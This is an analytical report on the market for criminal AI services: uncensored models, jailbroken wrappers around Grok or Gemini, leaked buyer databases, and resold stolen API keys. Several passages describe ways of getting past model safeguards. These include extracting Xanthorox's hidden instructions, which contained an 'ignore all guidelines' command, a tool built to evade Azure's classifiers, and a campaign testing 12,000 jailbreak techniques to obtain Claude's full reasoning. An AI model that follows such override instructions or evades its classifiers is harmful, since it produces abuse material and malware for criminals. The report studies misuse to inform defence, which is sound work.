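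To check the result, they asked 84 of these "uncensored" models 55 harmful questions. On average, the models answered 69 percent without refusing, compared with 23 percent for 22 ordinary open-weight models.

Of the 11,598 models, 8,647 are compressed versions of others, so the total overstates the variety on offer. Developers compress models so that they will run on cheaper computers.

The download figures are even easier to misread. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million. Nearly half of those are of the ten most popular models, most of which are general-purpose. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B, which Mistral released without safeguards as a base for other developers to build on. Most people who download it probably don't care that it answers forbidden questions. One person or automated system can also download the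 same model many times.

The supply of uncensored models would be hard to cut off. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5 percent of them as not suitable for all audiences, and a third had copies on other hosting sites.

### Sexual role-play and security work

Developers usually describe what their models are for, so the researchers searched these descriptions for keywords. Among the uncensored models, 3,446 had descriptions that advertised explicit role-play and 2,411 had descriptions that advertised sexual content. Descriptions of 807 models mentioned unrestricted coding, and those of only 413, or less than 4 percent, mentioned offensive cybersecurity (attacking computer systems, with or without permission). A model could appear in several categories.

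The applications built on these models show a similar pattern. The researchers identified 52 websites that used an uncensored model. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 general uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and eight explicit storytelling, with some overlap. Two of the seven directories the researchers searched list only sexual chatbots, so the true share of sexual services is probably lower. Their search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not have this bias. It found 229 programs that used uncensored models, most of them for benign purposes. The researchers judged 14 to be malicious, all of them for role-play or storytelling.

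*Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts explicit role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, alongside hacking and malicious code. This is misleading, because sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries. Someone who buys an uncensored model to produce it may not be breaking any law.

The researchers found that 29 of the 37 role-play sites included characters that users could steer into scenarios of child sexual abuse. Muah.AI, one of the sites they studied most closely, had rules against such characters and had begun to remove them, but some users tried to get around the rules with suggestive wording. These users want the text itself, not the help with code or fraud that sellers on hacking forums advertise.

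Muah.AI also gives some idea of the size of the market for sexual content. Its page on Discord, a chat platform, listed more than 14,000 active users, and subscriptions cost $19.99 to $99.99 a month. The researchers found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid, which sets a minimum for the number of subscribers. The more expensive subscriptions included mainstream models such as GPT-4.

Security work is harder to separate from crime. Companies hire specialists to attack their systems and find weaknesses, and these specialists may need the same code as criminals. WhiteRabbitNeo, one of the ten hacking sites, is marketed as an assistant for security staff, but its home page has displayed example requests for attack code, and members of criminal forums have recommended it. A count of its users would mix security staff with criminals.

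The study has little forum evidence. Of 16,106 listings that mentioned the name of an uncensored model, only 32 were relevant, because many model names are also ordinary words or names. Twenty of the 32 promoted an application. In the other 12, experienced members explained, largely for free, how to build a private chatbot, and together recommended 60 of the 61 models named in the whole set.

### Claims of home-made models in 2025 and 2026

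More recent sellers often claim to have built their own model. When researchers have identified the model, it has usually belonged to someone else.

In 2025, Cato Networks examined two new WormGPT products, one a wrapper around Grok and the other around Mixtral. Both were for sale on BreachForums, a large criminal forum. Cato concluded that the sellers had adapted existing models rather than building their own, The Record reported.

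Xanthorox's developer made much bolder claims, describing it as a set of custom models on dedicated servers, with no dependence on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The developer announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and advertised it on criminal forums from February 2025, at $300 a month. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, by the security company TrendAI, testers asked the chatbot for its hidden instructions and it provided them. The instructions included a command to ignore all guidelines, which a model built without any should not need, and a flirtatious female persona.

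The Xanthorox chatbot repeatedly identified itself as Google's Gemini Pro. This is weak evidence, because models often misidentify themselves. But TrendAI contacted Google, which investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox was "accessing our models in clear violation" of its policy. No other recent test has such strong evidence about the underlying model.

Xanthorox's developer sold it partly on privacy, but requests sent to Gemini pass through Google's systems, where Google can monitor them and cut off access. TrendAI suspects the developer left out web browsing because visits to criminal sites might have attracted Google's attention.

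Kriminal.ai repeated the pattern in 2026. The site appears in Google's search results, takes cryptocurrency and charges $12.99 to $99 a month, or ten cents a message. It is advertised as answering everything. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, from Malwarebytes' business security arm ThreatDown, traces the service to xAI's Grok through the site's own code. The chatbot's answers about itself also pointed to Grok. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) summarises ThreatDown's finding as a service that "owns almost nothing it sells". SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that researchers found no proprietary model or custom infrastructure behind it.

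Researchers have had less success identifying the models behind other products. Sophos could not verify the Luciferus seller's claim of a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and guessed with little confidence that the model was Qwen. Unit 42 reported that the sellers of WormGPT 4 would not say whether they had trained a model or were jailbreaking someone else's.

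MessiahGPT's operator claimed to have trained a model from scratch on unfiltered material, including dark web archives. Trellix confirmed that the service was live but could not check the technical claims. It still states without qualification that MessiahGPT is not a jailbreak applied to a commercial model. Paubox (2026), a secondary account, goes further and argues that running their own system protects the operators from enforcement by AI companies. Both statements depend on the operator's claim being true, and a similar claim by Xanthorox's developer was false.

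There is also an economic reason for doubt. Markovic reports Sophos's point that training a new model takes a great deal of expertise, data and computing power. MessiahGPT's subscriptions start at $8 a month, so its operator would need a great many customers to recover that cost. Adapting an open-weight model would be much cheaper and could still give the operator the independence that Paubox describes.

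The wider market seems to have moved in the same direction. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI-as-a-service* that, according to new threat intelligence, criminals are mainly sharing prompts, tools and access, and are less interested in developing their own AI.

### How well the newer services worked

The newer services generally produced better code than those of 2023, though nobody has tested them as systematically. Xanthorox wrote two programs for TrendAI that the testers found clear and effective, one that loaded hidden code and one that disguised a script. But its internet access option returned an error, and it had no information about reasonably recent software flaws and no store of criminal data. TrendAI concluded that it fell short of its advertising. The testers did not try phishing, because doing so risked a ban under the service's terms, and they could not test a separate version, Agentex,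 that was supposed to produce finished malware.

Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* says that a screen recording promoting Xanthorox was an advertising stunt, and that alarmist descriptions on security blogs increased the product's mystique.

Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a program to lock a victim's files and for a ransom note, and got both immediately. The researchers describe the program as functional but rudimentary. KawaiiGPT, the free alternative, gave similar results, with simpler code but a complete ransom note.

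Unit 42's conclusion that even novices can now run a complete ransomware operation is stronger than its tests support. Unit 42 itself says that the user would still have to break into the victim's system, which is usually a difficult part of the crime. The tests also included no novices. The researchers requested the programs and judged the results themselves, and as experts they could recognise mistakes and knew what to ask for next.

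Sophos tested Luciferus with a single request for simple malware that would control a computer remotely. On the cheapest subscription, Luciferus returned an explanation in Russian followed by code. Sophos did not run the code, so the test does not show whether it works.

Trellix relied mainly on advertisements. It calls Apex AI a "nation-state-grade" attack planner in a heading, but then says it cannot verify whether the tool consistently does what the seller claims. The best evidence Trellix gives is a program that exploited a known flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program. A possibly related seller posted the exploit as Apex AI's work but withheld the source code, so readers had only the seller's word that an AI had written it.

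None of these firms compared a service with a mainstream model, a free jailbreak or an existing hacking tool on the same task, so their results are little help in measuring uplift. According to Paubox's summary of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, most of the AI-assisted malware work that Verizon examined involved well-known methods, for which a median of 55 existing pieces of malware already did the same job. If the same is true of what customers request from these services, many customers are paying for new versions of something they could have found elsewhere.

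### What a purchase cannot reveal about the buyers

A test purchase can show whether the seller delivers, what the product will answer and sometimes which model it uses, but not who the other customers are. The researcher chooses the requests, so testing whether a product will write ransomware does not show how many customers want it. TrendAI suggests that Xanthorox's uncensored role-play may attract people with no criminal purpose.

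Sellers publish some figures about their users, but these are hard to trust. Kriminal.ai's home page listed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages sent when ThreatDown examined it. If both numbers are accurate, users sent about eight messages each on average, which suggests that most people tried the service briefly and left. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers when Unit 42 looked, and KawaiiGPT's developer reported just over 500 registered users. Both audiences are small compared with Muah.AI's 14,000, and they may include journalists and security researchers.

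Lin's team tried to find out whether anyone had used the services' output in a crime. They checked VirusTotal for the malicious programs from their tests and found that it had never received any of them. They also compared the phishing material with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing pages, and found no close match. This is only weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a model's output differs each time, a criminal would have asked for different things, and the sample of real emails was tiny.

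MessiahGPT is the only tested service reported to have been used by criminals, which Trellix could not have learned by testing the product. According to Cybersecurity Dive, researchers from Accenture and Google Cloud told the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 about hackers who had used it.

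## What leaked customer records and payments show about buyers

Leaked records can reveal more about customers than test purchases or forum posts, because they list the actual customers, including those who never post. For malicious AI services, the public evidence consists of one leak that a security company has studied, a database that may not be genuine, and cryptocurrency payments to WormGPT. Older leaks from other cheap criminal services are more detailed.

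### A service with 4,000 users and 200 payers

The clearest figures come from the Russian security company Positive Technologies, which examined the leaked source code of a service sold as hacking AI. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 users had bought access, according to Positive Investing's *ИИ в кибербезе*, a post on the company's blog for investors. The company examined the code as part of the study *AI and Cybersecurity 2027*, published in December 2026 with AI Talent Hub, part of ITMO University.

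The buyers got much less than the seller promised. The service ran on an open-weight Mistral model with hidden instructions to act like an unrestricted AI, and it based its answers on public cybersecurity articles. The seller also advertised automatic port scanning (checking which network entry points on a computer are open) and polymorphic viruses, which change their form to avoid detection, but neither function existed. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reports in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) that the service did little more than retell public material.

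These 200 sales are evidence of demand for criminal AI, but not of uplift. Some buyers may still have found the answers useful, but they could have got the articles and a Mistral model for free.

The published accounts don't name the service or give the users' ages, countries or occupations. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) nevertheless calls the buyers novice attackers, and SecurityLab's *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (2026) says that hackers fell for a con. Novices are a reasonable guess, since skilled users can run a Mistral model themselves. But skilled buyers could also have been fooled, because they couldn't inspect the product before paying either, and some customers may have been researchers or journalists.

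It is also unclear how much the 200 people spent. Positive Technologies found similar services on sale for $60 to $700. If every customer made one payment in that range, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

All the press reports rely on Positive Technologies, so they don't independently confirm its figures. The company sells security products and, like the firms that count forum mentions, could benefit from making criminal AI look frightening. Exaggeration is less of a worry here because the company reported that a supposedly dangerous product was mostly fake.

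### The alleged wormgpt.ai database

On 10 February 2026, a user of BreachForums posted what they said was the full user database of wormgpt.ai, with records of more than 19,000 people. SOCRadar, whose staff spotted the post, called the leak "alleged" and said the post advertised email addresses, payment-related data, subscription details, user identifiers and other account information.

Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* reports that the news site Cybernews examined a sample of the alleged leak, which listed each user's plan type, currency and amount paid. Cybernews thought the records looked consistent with those of real users and that the poster was credible enough to take seriously. WormGPT's operators had not confirmed the leak. A realistic sample can't establish that the other records are genuine, or that the 19,000 records belong to 19,000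 different people.

Even if the database is real, it is probably unrelated to the WormGPT of 2023, because wormgpt.ai is one of the two later sites that used the name without a verifiable link to its creator. SOCRadar thinks such sites are probably either wrappers around an existing model or scams that take money and provide nothing. The database would then list people who were drawn to a copycat by its famous name.

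It is also unclear how many of the 19,000 people paid. SOCRadar describes the victims of the leak as people who had paid for access, but it counts "users", and a subscription site can hold records for people who opened an account but never paid. Anyone with the full file could probably find out by counting the records that show a payment.

The file could also help identify the buyers. Zimmermann points out that someone could match its email addresses against other leaks, forum profiles and social media accounts. This might show whether customers had been active on hacking forums for years or had just arrived, but it would miss the more careful criminals, who use a new address for each purchase. Neither SOCRadar nor Zimmermann reports trying this.

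### How much money WormGPT made

Lin and colleagues estimated the revenue of the 2023 WormGPT from its cryptocurrency payments. Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions are public, so anyone who knows a seller's address can see what it has received. The researchers attributed one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address to WormGPT. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, these received 27 Bitcoin payments and 57 Ethereum payments. They checked that the amounts matched the service's prices and put the total at $28,325, or almost $16,000 a month.

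This total is almost certainly too high, because the paper's dollar values don't match market prices at the time. Lin and colleagues value receipts of 0.241 bitcoin at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, when the actual price in those weeks was around $25,000 to $30,000. They value receipts of 2.41 ether (the currency of Ethereum) at $1,542, or about $640 per ether, when the price was above $1,500.

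Most likely, $26,783 and $1,542 are the prices of one bitcoin and one ether in autumn 2023, and somebody forgot to multiply them by the amounts received. Multiplying gives a total of about $10,200 and an average payment of about $120, close to the €109 a month that the paper lists as WormGPT's price. The published figures would make the average Ethereum payment only $27, less than half the lowest monthly price WormGPT advertised.

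Some of this money may have come from people who got nothing. Payments continued for five weeks after the seller announced that WormGPT had closed, and other buyers complained on forums that they had paid and never received access. Lin's team also paid without receiving access, so the 84 payments may include the team's own. The payments probably came from at most 84 customers, and from fewer if anyone renewed.

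The seller gave a higher number, telling Krebs on Security in August 2023 that roughly 200 customers had paid so far. He may have been exaggerating, but both figures could be right, since Lin's payment records start three weeks after the launch and cover only two addresses. If 200 people each paid for one month at the €60 to €100 that SOCRadar reports, the seller would have earned €12,000 to €20,000, which is a decent return for a few weeks of sales but small for a criminal enterprise.

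The seller also said that some customers had tried to create ransomware and phishing scams and that a few were researchers, according to Krebs on Security. He said he had blocked the topics of ransomware, financial crime, murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping and child sexual abuse material. Customers may have asked about all of these, or he may have added some to make the service look more respectable.

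A much larger number had already appeared on 21 July 2023, when DataBreaches.Net reposted the start of an article by Tushar Subhra Dutta under a headline saying that WormGPT had gained over 5,000 subscribers in a week. These were subscribers to its Telegram channel, though the article still presented them as a sign of rapid adoption by criminals. The channel was free to follow and was getting a lot of press attention at the time. If the seller's figure of 200 paying customers is correct, the channel had about 25 followers for each one.

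### From registered users to paying customers

In the leak that Positive Technologies studied, about 5 percent of registered users had paid. If the same were true of wormgpt.ai, about 950 of its 19,000 users would have paid.

This calculation shows how much the two numbers can differ, but it is not an estimate of wormgpt.ai's sales. The 5 percent comes from a single service, and the share could be very different on a site with different prices or payment methods, or with a free trial. A famous name like WormGPT probably attracts more people who are only curious. The calculation also assumes that the 19,000 records include everyone who opened an account. If the site created a record only when someone subscribed, nearly all the records would belong to paying customers.

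Records from attack-for-hire sites, or "booters", show how much the share can vary. A customer enters a target on the booter's web page, and the booter floods that target with traffic to force it offline. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) uses leaked databases from two booters, Asylum Stresser and Lizard Stresser, and eight weeks of data collected from a third, VDO, which openly displayed its users and attacks. The last column of the table is each service's revenue divided by its number of payers.

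| Service | Period | Users | Payers | Share who paid | Revenue per payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Stresser | October 2011 – March 2013 | 26,075 | 3,963 | 15% | $9 |
| Lizard Stresser | December 2014 – January 2015 | 12,935 | 176 | 1.4% | $19 |
| VDO | December 2014 – February 2015 | 11,975 | 2,779 | 23% | $19 (estimated) |

Applied to 19,000 users, these shares would give anything from about 260 to 4,400 payers.

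Part of this variation comes from how the researchers got the data. The VDO data includes only people who logged in during the eight weeks. It leaves out anyone who had opened an account earlier and never returned, which raises the share who paid. The Lizard Stresser leak covers only the service's first two weeks, so some users may have paid later.

Payment options and publicity probably also contributed to Lizard Stresser's low share. It accepted only Bitcoin, while the other two took PayPal at least sometimes. Of Lizard Stresser's 225 support tickets, 42 mentioned wanting to pay by PayPal, including one from a self-described "huge fan" who had no bitcoins. The group behind the service had just attacked the PlayStation and Xbox networks on Christmas Day, and Karami and colleagues think the coverage may have led many people to sign up out of curiosity.

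Both explanations are relevant to malicious AI services, which often take cryptocurrency and sometimes get a lot of press. If paying in cryptocurrency puts people off, a low share of paying users doesn't mean the rest had no interest in buying. Some might pay if a seller found a way to take cards.

### How booter customers spent their money

Most booter customers spent very little. Asylum Stresser took in about $35,000 over 18 months, or $9 per paying customer. Almost half of that revenue came from renewals, so at least some customers were satisfied enough to pay again. Nobody has published the share of revenue from renewals for a malicious AI service. That figure would be useful because customers who were only curious, or who felt cheated, would be unlikely to renew.

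These small payments bought many attacks. Asylum Stresser's records list 483,373, or about 120 per paying customer. Lizard Stresser's customers averaged about 90 each in two weeks. The attacks were often short (27 minutes on average at VDO) and mostly hit home internet connections and gaming servers, though a few hit government, news and police sites.

Using a booter takes hardly any skill. Karami and colleagues inferred from this that customers are generally relatively unsophisticated, but the databases contain no measure of ability. Malicious AI services advertise the same convenience, but their customers still have to use the phishing email or malware that the chatbot produces, whereas a booter carries out the attack itself. An AI subscription sold to a novice will therefore probably lead to far fewer completed crimes than a booter subscription.

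According to information PayPal gave the researchers, nearly 48 percent of the subscribers' accounts were in the United States and about 10 percent were in Germany. The services were all in English and the figures leave out anyone who paid another way, so they provide little evidence about buyers on the Russian-language forums where Apex AI and Luciferus were for sale.

Karami and colleagues also had better evidence that their leaked data was authentic than anyone has yet given for the wormgpt.ai leak. Specialists who defend against these attacks found their own test accounts in the Asylum Stresser database. For Lizard Stresser, the researchers checked the payments against the public Bitcoin record.

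### Who bought stolen passwords

WeLeakInfo, a website that sold searches of more than 12 billion stolen usernames and passwords, had many more customers than any malicious AI service for which figures are public. The FBI and police in other countries seized the site in January 2020, but the FBI then let one of its old domain names expire. A hacker registered the domain, used it to reset the password for WeLeakInfo's account with the payment company Stripe, and published the account's records. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that the records covered about 24,000 people who had paid by card.

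Everyone in this leak had paid, and WeLeakInfo had more customers than the file shows because it left out anyone who used PayPal or Bitcoin. Even so, the file lists about 120 times as many paying customers as the AI service that Positive Technologies studied had. WeLeakInfo had several years to attract them, and some may have been checking their own passwords. But the service was cheap, required no skill and did what it advertised, and tens of thousands of people paid for it with their own bank cards.

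Many of them were also careless. The leaked records included full names, home addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which professional criminals would normally try to hide.

The best information about these customers' ages comes from the British police, who arrested 21 WeLeakInfo customers in late 2020, before the Stripe records leaked. All were men aged 18 to 38. The Hacker News' *Police arrest 21 WeLeakInfo customers* (2020) reports that police suspected nine of computer misuse, nine of fraud and three of both. Officers also seized more than £41,000 in bitcoin. *21 arrests in nationwide cyber crackdown* (2020) reports that they visited another 69 people aged 16 to 40 to warn them that they might be breaking the law, and served 60 of them with cease and desist notices.

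This fits the common picture of the low-skill offender as a young man, but the police selected these 90 people for arrest because they suspected them of using the stolen passwords for other crimes. The group also excludes customers outside the UK and any whom the police could not identify.

According to the police statement, which HSToday also carried, some of those arrested had also bought remote access trojans, which give an attacker control of someone else's computer, and crypters, which hide malware from antivirus programs. These customers were assembling attacks from parts that other people had made. If buyers of malicious AI services do the same, an AI subscription may be a small part of what they buy, and the AI service's customer records alone would make them look less capable than they are.

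## The trade in stolen and resold access to mainstream models

WeLeakInfo sold stolen passwords of every kind. Other sellers now specialise in logins and API keys for mainstream AI models. Their trade is probably bigger than the market for jailbreaks, but many of their customers never ask a model for anything it would refuse.

### From a stolen login to a subscription

Much of the supply comes from infostealers, malware that copies passwords and session cookies from infected computers. Okta found login tokens for AI accounts in a batch of data stolen from 5,871 machines and released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. A thief could in theory use any unexpired token to enter the account without a password. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some infostealers also look for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain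 text. The article covers a September report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks criminals and spies.

The thief and the reseller may be different people. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a group that Google calls UNC6780, which collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminal groups.

When an account stops working, resellers who pool accounts can replace it without customers noticing. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* lists three things resellers charge for: a subscription account, a set amount of text, or a set number of requests of any length.

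The owners of stolen accounts can face large bills. In April 2026, a software architect received a $25,000 bill for use he had not authorised, Okta reports. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident response firm Mandiant, describes fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies.

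These bills measure how much the customers used, valued at the official price, but not what the reseller earned or how many customers there were. A reseller who charges a tenth of the official price would take in $10,000 on use that costs the victim $100,000. One customer running an automated program can use as much as thousands of people chatting.

### Discounts and replacement guarantees

The *Financial Times* reported on the trade on 26 September 2026, after interviewing John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google Threat Intelligence Group. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, says that Google's researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97 percent. ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, so the largest discount would cut the highest price to $6.

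Most discounts are probably smaller. Okta found discounts of 70 to 90 percent, and Techzine mentions an earlier campaign in which resellers charged 40 to 60 percent less than the official price. A service called Jet Night offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. According to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), Google believes the service runs on stolen keys.

Mitchell reports that average prices for AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled during 2026, as demand for Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools rose sharply. Even after such an increase, prices can still be far below official ones. Part of the increase may also reflect a change in what is on sale, since accounts with expensive coding plans cost more than basic ones.

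Some sellers promise a free replacement login if the model maker bans the first. eSentire found an undated advertisement for shared use of someone's ChatGPT Plus account at $6.99 a month or $34.99 a year, with free replacement for one month only. A customer who paid for a year would bear the risk of a ban for the other eleven months. Sellers may also break their promises, and some who advertise discounted Claude access on forums have nothing to sell.

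If the seller honors the guarantee, bans deter customers much less. A customer with a guarantee loses a little time and the seller loses one of many accounts, while a person who uses a jailbreak on their own account may lose it and have to open another under a different name. Sellers presumably offer the guarantee because they expect bans and can replace accounts cheaply.

Hultquist argues that cheap access gives attackers an economic advantage over defenders, who pay full price for the same models. In a second Chinese account of the interview, *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, 龙 calls this an imbalance of costs. The argument is persuasive for attackers who run automated programs day and night. But a novice who wants help with a few phishing emails would save only a few dollars a month, and could use a free product instead.

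Some intruders steal computing power to run their own models. Hultquist compares this to the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Mitchell describes an intruder who used an exposed access token to get into a company's cloud account, then switched on its AI services, rented machines and asked for a higher limit on graphics hardware. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. Techzine says the group did this to avoid the monitoring on commercial models.

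### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A lawsuit gives the most detailed public account of how one of these networks operated. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia on 27 February 2025, alleges that a group used stolen keys to make images with OpenAI's DALL-E, which Microsoft offers through its Azure cloud. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. These are Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings.

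Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using keys belonging to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to generate prohibited content. Microsoft doesn't know how the group stole all of the keys, but says at least one defendant had been active on a website for trading breached data.

The service had two main parts. A program called de3u gave users a simple page for requesting images, so people who could not write code could still use a stolen key. A reverse proxy, a server between the users and Microsoft, passed on their requests with a stolen key attached and sent back the images.

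Microsoft links de3u's website and source code to a defendant in Iran, and the proxy software to a person in Illinois. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complications if there were also a criminal case. Defendants in Britain and Vietnam allegedly ran versions of the proxy that gave access to Azure and several other companies' models, while one in Hong Kong allegedly had a version for Google's cloud. A person in Austria was associated with a website the network used.

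The line between builders and resellers is less clear than this suggests. The complaint alleges that five of these people, or some of those five, sold the network's capabilities to others, with detailed instructions for making harmful content. It doesn't list prices or specify who sold what.

The complaint also describes seven users. Four allegedly made harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, used the stolen access but did not seem to make anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Microsoft doesn't say what those three made or whether any of the seven paid.

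These seven are too few to show what most users wanted. The sample is also skewed, because Microsoft found the network by investigating prohibited images and so was more likely to find the people who made them. Even so, three of the seven apparently wanted only ordinary pictures.

Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images, and it seeks damages for at least 2,500 acts of bypassing its technical protections. Azure checked requests and images with classifiers, and de3u had features intended to help users get past these classifiers. The four people who made abusive images therefore got stolen access and help with jailbreaking in one product. The other three had the same product but apparently didn't use its jailbreaking features.

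Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, and says the group would otherwise have kept using them after September 2024. It expects the defendants to resume if they get new keys.

After Microsoft first sued, several suspected members emailed its lawyers and blamed one another. One email, which Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces, named a website that sold Azure keys and a proxy with more than 3,500 users. The figure is weak evidence because the sender may have exaggerated to direct attention at a rival, but it is at least plausible for a popular relay. According to Okta, Poison Claude, the relay that ran on promotional credits, had nearly 900 active users. That is more than four times the 200 buyers of the malicious AI service in the leak that Positive Technologies studied, although some active users may not have paid.

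### What people asked for with stolen keys

Researchers can learn more about users by watching a stolen key in use. Sysdig, the cloud security company that coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, investigated attackers who had stolen cloud credentials and were testing them on ten AI services. It found signs of a reverse proxy, which suggested that the attackers meant to sell access. Sysdig estimated that such use could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. But the attackers were mostly checking which services the credentials could access, so the investigation revealed more about the sellers than about what their customers wanted.

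Permiso, another cloud security company, recorded the requests themselves for *When AI Gets Hijacked* (2024). Its researchers deliberately exposed an Amazon cloud key on GitHub and turned on full logging. Someone soon found the key and connected it to what appeared to be a role-play chat service. Over two days, the researchers saw more than 75,000 successful requests, almost all of them sexual and some involving child sexual abuse. The service used common jailbreaks to make the model comply.

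This is strong evidence that sexual role-play can account for nearly all the traffic on a stolen key. It also agrees with the study of uncensored models, in which sexual role-play was the most common service. But Permiso exposed only one key, and one service probably sent most of the requests, so the share could be very different on a relay for programmers. Role-play also inflates the number of requests because each message in a conversation is a new request, so the 75,000 requests could have come from a few hundred people.

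Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more recent case in which suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from companies they had broken into. One of them had no need for a reseller and used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The same report describes a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour writing a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic singled out this account because of the subject, so the case does not show what most of the relay's customers were doing.

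### Four reasons to buy access

Some customers want forbidden output, as most of the people in Permiso's logs did. They need a jailbreak as well as an account. They may find the jailbreak for free, write it themselves or get it as part of the service.

Other customers want an expensive model for less money. Packages that allow requests of any length are especially good value for programmers, who often send a model large amounts of code, but are of little use to someone with one short forbidden question.

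Criminals may also buy resold access to save money. Anthropic found a studio in China that used resold access to run more than 20 dating apps with fake profiles. The studio told users that they were talking to real people, but Claude wrote most of the messages, about 2.36 million in two weeks. The studio did not need a jailbreak, because its instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot and Claude complied in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

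This studio was also one of many customers in countries that the AI companies do not serve. Anthropic restricts access from countries including China, Russia and Iran. Resellers there, some known as "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They also use stolen keys. Most of their customers probably want help with ordinary work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses.

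The heaviest users are companies that collect a model's answers to train a rival, which is called distillation. Google says that distillation is a common technique with legitimate uses, but that doing it to its Gemini models without permission breaks the terms of service. Anthropic says it has stopped campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese AI developers since February 2026, and gives the volume for five of them.

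| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial interest in portraying them as thieves. It attributes the campaigns to them with high confidence, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Google has reported similar campaigns against its own models, some with more than 100 million prompts, according to Mitchell. That supports the claim that collection happens on this scale, but it doesn't support Anthropic's attribution of each campaign.

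Alibaba's use peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 80 times the daily average on Permiso's exposed key. A few corporate customers can therefore dominate reseller traffic, so an estimate of jailbreak demand based on the volume of stolen or resold use would be far too high.

The collectors can also get data from the resellers' other customers. Some relays save conversations and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a relay that offered only American models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was meant to harvest conversations. A developer who buys cheap access through one of these relays may be paying a rival AI company and also giving it training data.

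Some people use resold access without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and working credentials this way. A count of resold requests would therefore include requests from people who never chose to buy access to Claude.

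### What a content classifier can and cannot catch

A content classifier can stop both paying customers and people with stolen keys from getting malware or abusive images. But most requests from bargain hunters, people in excluded countries and companies collecting training data are about permitted subjects. A request to fix a program looks the same whether the user paid full price, stole the account or intends to train another model on the answer.

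The useful evidence of stolen or resold access is where an account logs in, how it is paid for, and whether many accounts act in coordination. Model makers act on that evidence with identity checks and bans. Tightening the classifier would not solve the problem, because blocking ordinary coding requests on the grounds that some come from stolen accounts would also block legitimate developers.

The problem also affects requests about dangerous subjects. Anthropic's biology classifier did not block the orthopoxvirus application, because the proposed work was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening the virus. It also let through most of the work of two researchers in state research programmes who were redesigning toxins, apparently for medical purposes. Anthropic says this was by design, since the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The company banned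 both researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region. It concluded that it cannot judge the purpose of such research from the text alone and needs to know who the user is.

Classifiers can still help against collectors. Anthropic has built some that detect attempts to extract Claude's abilities, whatever the subject of the requests, and uses them with account data to find the networks behind the requests.

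Some collectors also use jailbreaks, in the broad sense of the word. Claude normally shows only a summary of its reasoning, and several companies tried to get the full version because it is more valuable for training. One tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. The company developed these jailbreaks itself rather than buying them. Because it wanted Claude's reasoning on ordinary tasks, there was often no forbidden subject for a content classifier to detect.

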